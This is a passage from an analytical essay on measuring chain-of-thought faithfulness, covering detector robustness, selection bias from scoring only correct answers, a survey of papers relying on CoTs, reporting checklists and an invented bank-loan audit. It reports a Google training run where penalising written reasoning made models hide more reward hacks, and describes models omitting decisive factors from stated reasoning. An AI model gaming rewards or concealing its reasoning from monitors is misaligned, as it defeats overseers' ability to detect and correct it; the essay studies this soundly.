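Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, applied this idea to six detectors trained to recognise unfaithful CoTs. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on familiar data, but only 0.48 to 0.65 on CoTs in another language. The researchers also changed CoTs in ways meant to preserve their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing them or reordering their steps. The five existing types of detector reversed their verdicts roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The researchers' own detector, SIFT, did so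 only 10% of the time, but it gave no verdict on 51% of the CoTs. It had no significant advantage over the average of four copies of an existing detector when both gave verdicts on the same share of CoTs.

The paper attributes over 80% of the reversals to random variation between training runs and concludes that changes in the data are the smaller problem. Its figures support this for only one of the six detectors, where random variation accounts for 0.232 of a reversal rate of 0.282. The share is 27% for SIFT and exactly 30% for each of the other four, which is odd for separate measurements. On these figures, changes in the data caused most of the reversals in those five detectors.

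Some reversals may also have been correct. One supposedly harmless change was switching to a different family of model, which may give more or less faithful explanations. The researchers checked that the faithfulness label stayed the same, but acknowledge that the underlying computation may have changed. The labels come from planting decisive cues that the CoT leaves out and from human audits, so they reflect both the completeness of the CoT and readers' judgements.

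Mohammad and colleagues also prove that if a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism respond identically to every intervention a detector uses, the detector must give them the same score, whatever the test cases. The counting and lookup versions of the loan model are such a pair for a detector that has access only to inputs and answers.

### Which cases a test counts

Many tests leave out some cases, which can make their averages misleading even if they judge every included explanation correctly. Hint tests, for example, count only answers that switched, and Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in correct answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) works out what happens when a test counts only correct answers.

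They gave models arithmetic problems with several steps, then changed an intermediate value in the problem and asked again. A model passes if it gives the right answer to the changed problem. These are the results for GLM-5.3:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed after the change | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| Failed after the change | 216 | 277 | 493 |
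| Total | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 50.7% for all problems and 299/515, or 58.1%, for those the model first answered correctly. The gap is 7.4 percentage points. If *A* is 1 for a pass and *C* is 1 for a correct original answer, and both are 0 otherwise, then

gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074. The gap disappears if passing is uncorrelated with being correct, or if every original answer is correct.

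Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant. Leaving out incorrect answers also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first of the four on all problems but third on those answered correctly, although the differences are small enough to be noise. Difficulty explains part of the gap. GLM-5.3 passed 92% of the problems with one editable step but only 38% of those with three, and it also answered fewer of the three-step problems correctly. Variation in the number of steps accounts for 43% of its gap.

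The size of these gaps may differ in other tests. Pan and Pan changed the problem but didn't change the CoT, so passing mostly means solving a second, similar problem, and a model that solves one is more likely to solve the other. A pass doesn't show that the CoT produced the answer. But the formula is plain algebra and holds for any yes-or-no score. In the *FaithCoT-Bench* labels, for example, 963 of 1,303 CoTs (74%) are faithful, compared with 682 of the 789 with correct answers (86%). Keeping only the correct answers would raise the reported rate by 12.5 points.

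Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case whenever possible. This suits tests that alter a CoT, since any answer can depend on the text before it. It doesn't suit hint tests, because there is nothing to check when the hint has no effect. Restricting a hint test further, to correct answers, would be pointless because it would remove every case if the hints point to wrong options and none if they point to the right ones.

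## Reporting a faithfulness result and judging someone else's

A paper can depend on faithfulness without mentioning it, for example if its method finds a model's errors by reading the CoT. Barez and colleagues therefore needed a rule for deciding which papers to count before they could reach their estimate of 217 in 1,000 (21.7%).

### How 1,000 papers used the chain of thought

They took the most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. A program extracted the main framing passages of each paper and every sentence with a word such as "interpretability" or "transparency". GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of these excerpts per paper and assigned one of five levels, the lowest two of which share a row here:

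| Level | What the paper does with the CoT | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Makes no claim about interpretability, or mentions it only as framing | 63.1% |
| 2 | Presents the CoT to readers as an explanation but builds nothing on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | Treats the CoT as an account of the model's process in part of its method | 18.6% |
| 4 | Relies on the CoT for oversight, or to argue that a system is safe to deploy | 3.1% |

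GPT-4o was prompted to suppose it had been proved that CoTs don't reflect the model's computation, and to identify which of the paper's claims would then be false. If a method or a safety argument would fail, the paper belonged in level 3 or 4. These two levels make up the 21.7%, and the monthly share did not decline.

The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous robotics (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for medicine runs from 26% to 56%. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its CoT reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the CoT would try to fix the wrong fault.

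The 21.7% may be too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80% of them. That standard is lenient because it treats levels 2 and 3 as agreeing, even though the difference between them decides whether a paper belongs in the 21.7%. They also rejected 10 of the papers that GPT-4o had put in level 3 or 4. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, the same proportion as in the full set, they rejected nearly half. The true share would then be about 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed.

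Nine of the ten rejected papers use CoTs inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, but make no explicit claim about interpretability. GPT-4o's prompt lists "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of level 3, so GPT-4o was probably following its instructions, while the human annotator wanted an explicit claim. To know how many papers would fail if CoTs were unfaithful, a reader needs to know which rule produced the count.

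The survey also measures how many papers rely on CoTs without showing how many of them neglected to test faithfulness. GPT-4o recorded whether each paper had tested it, but Barez and colleagues don't report how many of the 217 had.

### What a report has to contain

Barez and colleagues want anyone who offers a CoT as an explanation in a critical field to report faithfulness tests alongside it, but they don't specify which tests. Whatever the test, a reader needs the following information to interpret the result.

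| Item | What to state | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and definition | The sentence that the result is meant to support, and the definition of faithfulness it assumes | Whether the test could have supported the claim |
| Explanation | Whether it is a CoT, a final reply or a post-hoc explanation, and the model version and settings | Whether the result applies to the text that users read |
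| Intervention | What the tester changed, with examples | Whether the model reacted to the meaning of the change or to its oddness |
| Cases scored | How many cases the tester began with, how many counted, and the rule for leaving out the rest | Whether the score describes most cases or a selected few |
| Judge | The judge model or search rule, its full prompt, and how often it errs in each direction | How much of the score comes from the judge's mistakes |
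| Baseline | The result with no change, or with a change that shouldn't matter | How much would have happened anyway |
| Uncertainty | The counts, a confidence interval, and the variation between runs and judges | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Second test | The result of a test that assumes another definition | Whether the explanation fails in a way the first test can't detect |

A confidence interval alone can make a result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the chance variation from a limited number of cases. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, two classifiers had 95% intervals of 81.9% to 83.3% and 68.8% to 70.6% on the same CoTs. The paper therefore recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 cases for $48.99.

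Seemingly minor settings also belong in the report. The pipeline in that study cut each CoT to 4,000 characters before passing it to the judge models, so the judges would have missed any acknowledgement in the removed text.

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Suppose the judge accepts a share *s* of the CoTs that really acknowledge a factor and wrongly accepts a share *f* of those that don't. If it accepts a share *q* of all the CoTs, the estimated true share is

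*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10, a measured score of 30% becomes 0.20/0.70, or 29%. A measured score of 10% becomes zero, because the judge's false acceptances could account for all of it. The error rates have to be measured on CoTs similar to the ones being scored, since a judge's reliability may vary with the kind of hint.

Scoring the same hint test with a second judge does not count as a second test, because it still assumes completeness. The most useful second test is the one most likely to show that the claim is false. If a tester can't run it, for example because the provider doesn't let outsiders edit the CoT, the remedy is to narrow the claim.

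### Reading a published figure

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone could be mistaken for an improvement.

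The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage, including a third figure, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The shortcuts are reward hacks, which are ways of earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might detect the tests it has to pass and print the expected results.

| Figure | What it counts | What it bears on |
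|---|---|---|
| Fell by 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared | No definition of faithfulness by itself |
| Rose by 26% | Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | What the model did, not how it explained it |
| Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Reward hacks that the model did not put into words, as a share of all reward hacks | Completeness |

The 61% and 26% are relative changes, so a 61% fall would take a term from 10% of CoTs to 3.9%. The other two percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all solutions. If one in ten solutions were a hack, silent hacks would make up 3.6% of all solutions at the end of training.

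The 61% also can't be the fall in the number of acknowledged hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 88.8 of them acknowledged. A 61% fall would leave 34.6 acknowledged hacks. Those would be 63.6% of all hacks at the end, so the total would have fallen to about 54, even though the features associated with hacking had become more common. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as those features did, there would be 126 at the end, 80 acknowledged and 46 silent. Acknowledged hacks would then have fallen by only 10%, while silent hacks quadrupled. The model may instead have used fewer of the terms each time it acknowledged a hack, or stopped using them when it considered a hack and rejected it.

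Fewer hacking-related terms could mean fewer hacks or more concealment, so the 61% alone is weak evidence about faithfulness. The silent share is more informative because it is the fraction of actual hacks that the CoT didn't disclose. Like a hint test, it measures completeness for one kind of influence and doesn't bear on the other three definitions.

Google's baseline was a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the reward, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole rise in silent hacking. If the baseline run had also begun with 11.2% silent hacks, and hacking had risen by 26% while the number of acknowledged hacks stayed the same, the silent share would have reached 30% without any penalty (1 − 88.8/126). Comparing the silent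 share in both runs would be most useful.

The result also depends on how reliably Google can identify a hack from the solution alone. If a detector mistakes an honest solution for a hack, the CoT has no hack to mention, so the case counts as silent. If one in ten flagged hacks were such mistakes, they could account for nearly all of the initial 11.2%, but at least 26 points of the final 36.4% would remain. A steady error rate could therefore substantially distort the starting level without explaining the rise.

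Google describes the run as small and not part of any production model, so the 36.4% is not a measurement of Gemini 4 Argon. A fair summary is that, in one small run with a penalty on the written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned more than tripled. This result reasonably supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but it is not a good basis for estimating how much such a penalty would hide in another model.

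### A model report

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants to show customers its loan model's CoT as "the reasoning behind our decision". That phrase implies that the decision causally depended on the CoT and that the CoT is complete, so auditors test for both. They set the pass marks before running either test. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
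| Claim | The stated reasons help to produce the decision | The CoT gives the postcode as a reason when the postcode decides the outcome |
| Definition | Causal dependence | Completeness, for one factor |
| Explanation | The CoT that customers would see, from one model version at its normal temperature | The same |
| Intervention | Replace the first stated reason with its opposite, using a sentence the model wrote about another applicant, then delete the rest and let the model finish | Switch between a favoured and an ordinary postcode and change nothing else |
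| Cases scored | All 400 applications in the sample | 160 of 1,000 applications: those with the same decision in all ten runs with one postcode and the opposite decision in all ten with the other |
| Judge | None; a program reads the decision | A judge model decides whether the CoT gives the postcode as a reason. On 200 CoTs labelled by people, it accepted 90 of the 100 that did and 5 of the 100 that didn't |
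| Baseline | Rewording the reason without changing its meaning changed 24 of 400 decisions (6%) | In 160 applications where the postcode never changed the decision, the judge accepted 8 CoTs (5%) |
| Pass mark | At least 50 percentage points above the baseline | At least 90% |
| Result | 292 of 400 decisions changed (73%) | The judge accepted 40 of 160 CoTs (25%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 68% to 77% | 19% to 32% |
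| Verdict | Pass, at 67 points above the baseline | Fail |

The second test runs each application ten times with each postcode to exclude switches that happen by chance. Even if the model decided every run by coin toss, only about two applications in a million would meet the rule. However, the rule is strict enough that the test covers only strong, consistent effects of the postcode. The auditors read one randomly chosen CoT per application.

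Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the score from 25% to (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 24%. The range is about 9% to 37% after allowing for uncertainty in both the score and the judge's error rates. A keyword search found some mention of the postcode in 88 of the 160 CoTs (55%), so the model would also fail under the more lenient rule of counting any mention. The 5% baseline equals the judge's false-acceptance rate, which suggests that the CoTs seldom cite the postcode when it makes no difference.

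The auditors' conclusion reads:

> Reversing a stated reason usually changed the model's decision, so the stated reasons usually influence decisions on applications like these. When the postcode decided the outcome, about three quarters of the CoTs did not give it as a reason. The bank can therefore say that the stated reasons usually influence the decision and that the CoT may leave out other factors, including the postcode, but it should not present the CoT as "the reasoning behind our decision". We tested one model version and one omitted factor. We did not test whether customers can use the CoT to predict other decisions, or whether it matches the model's internal computation.
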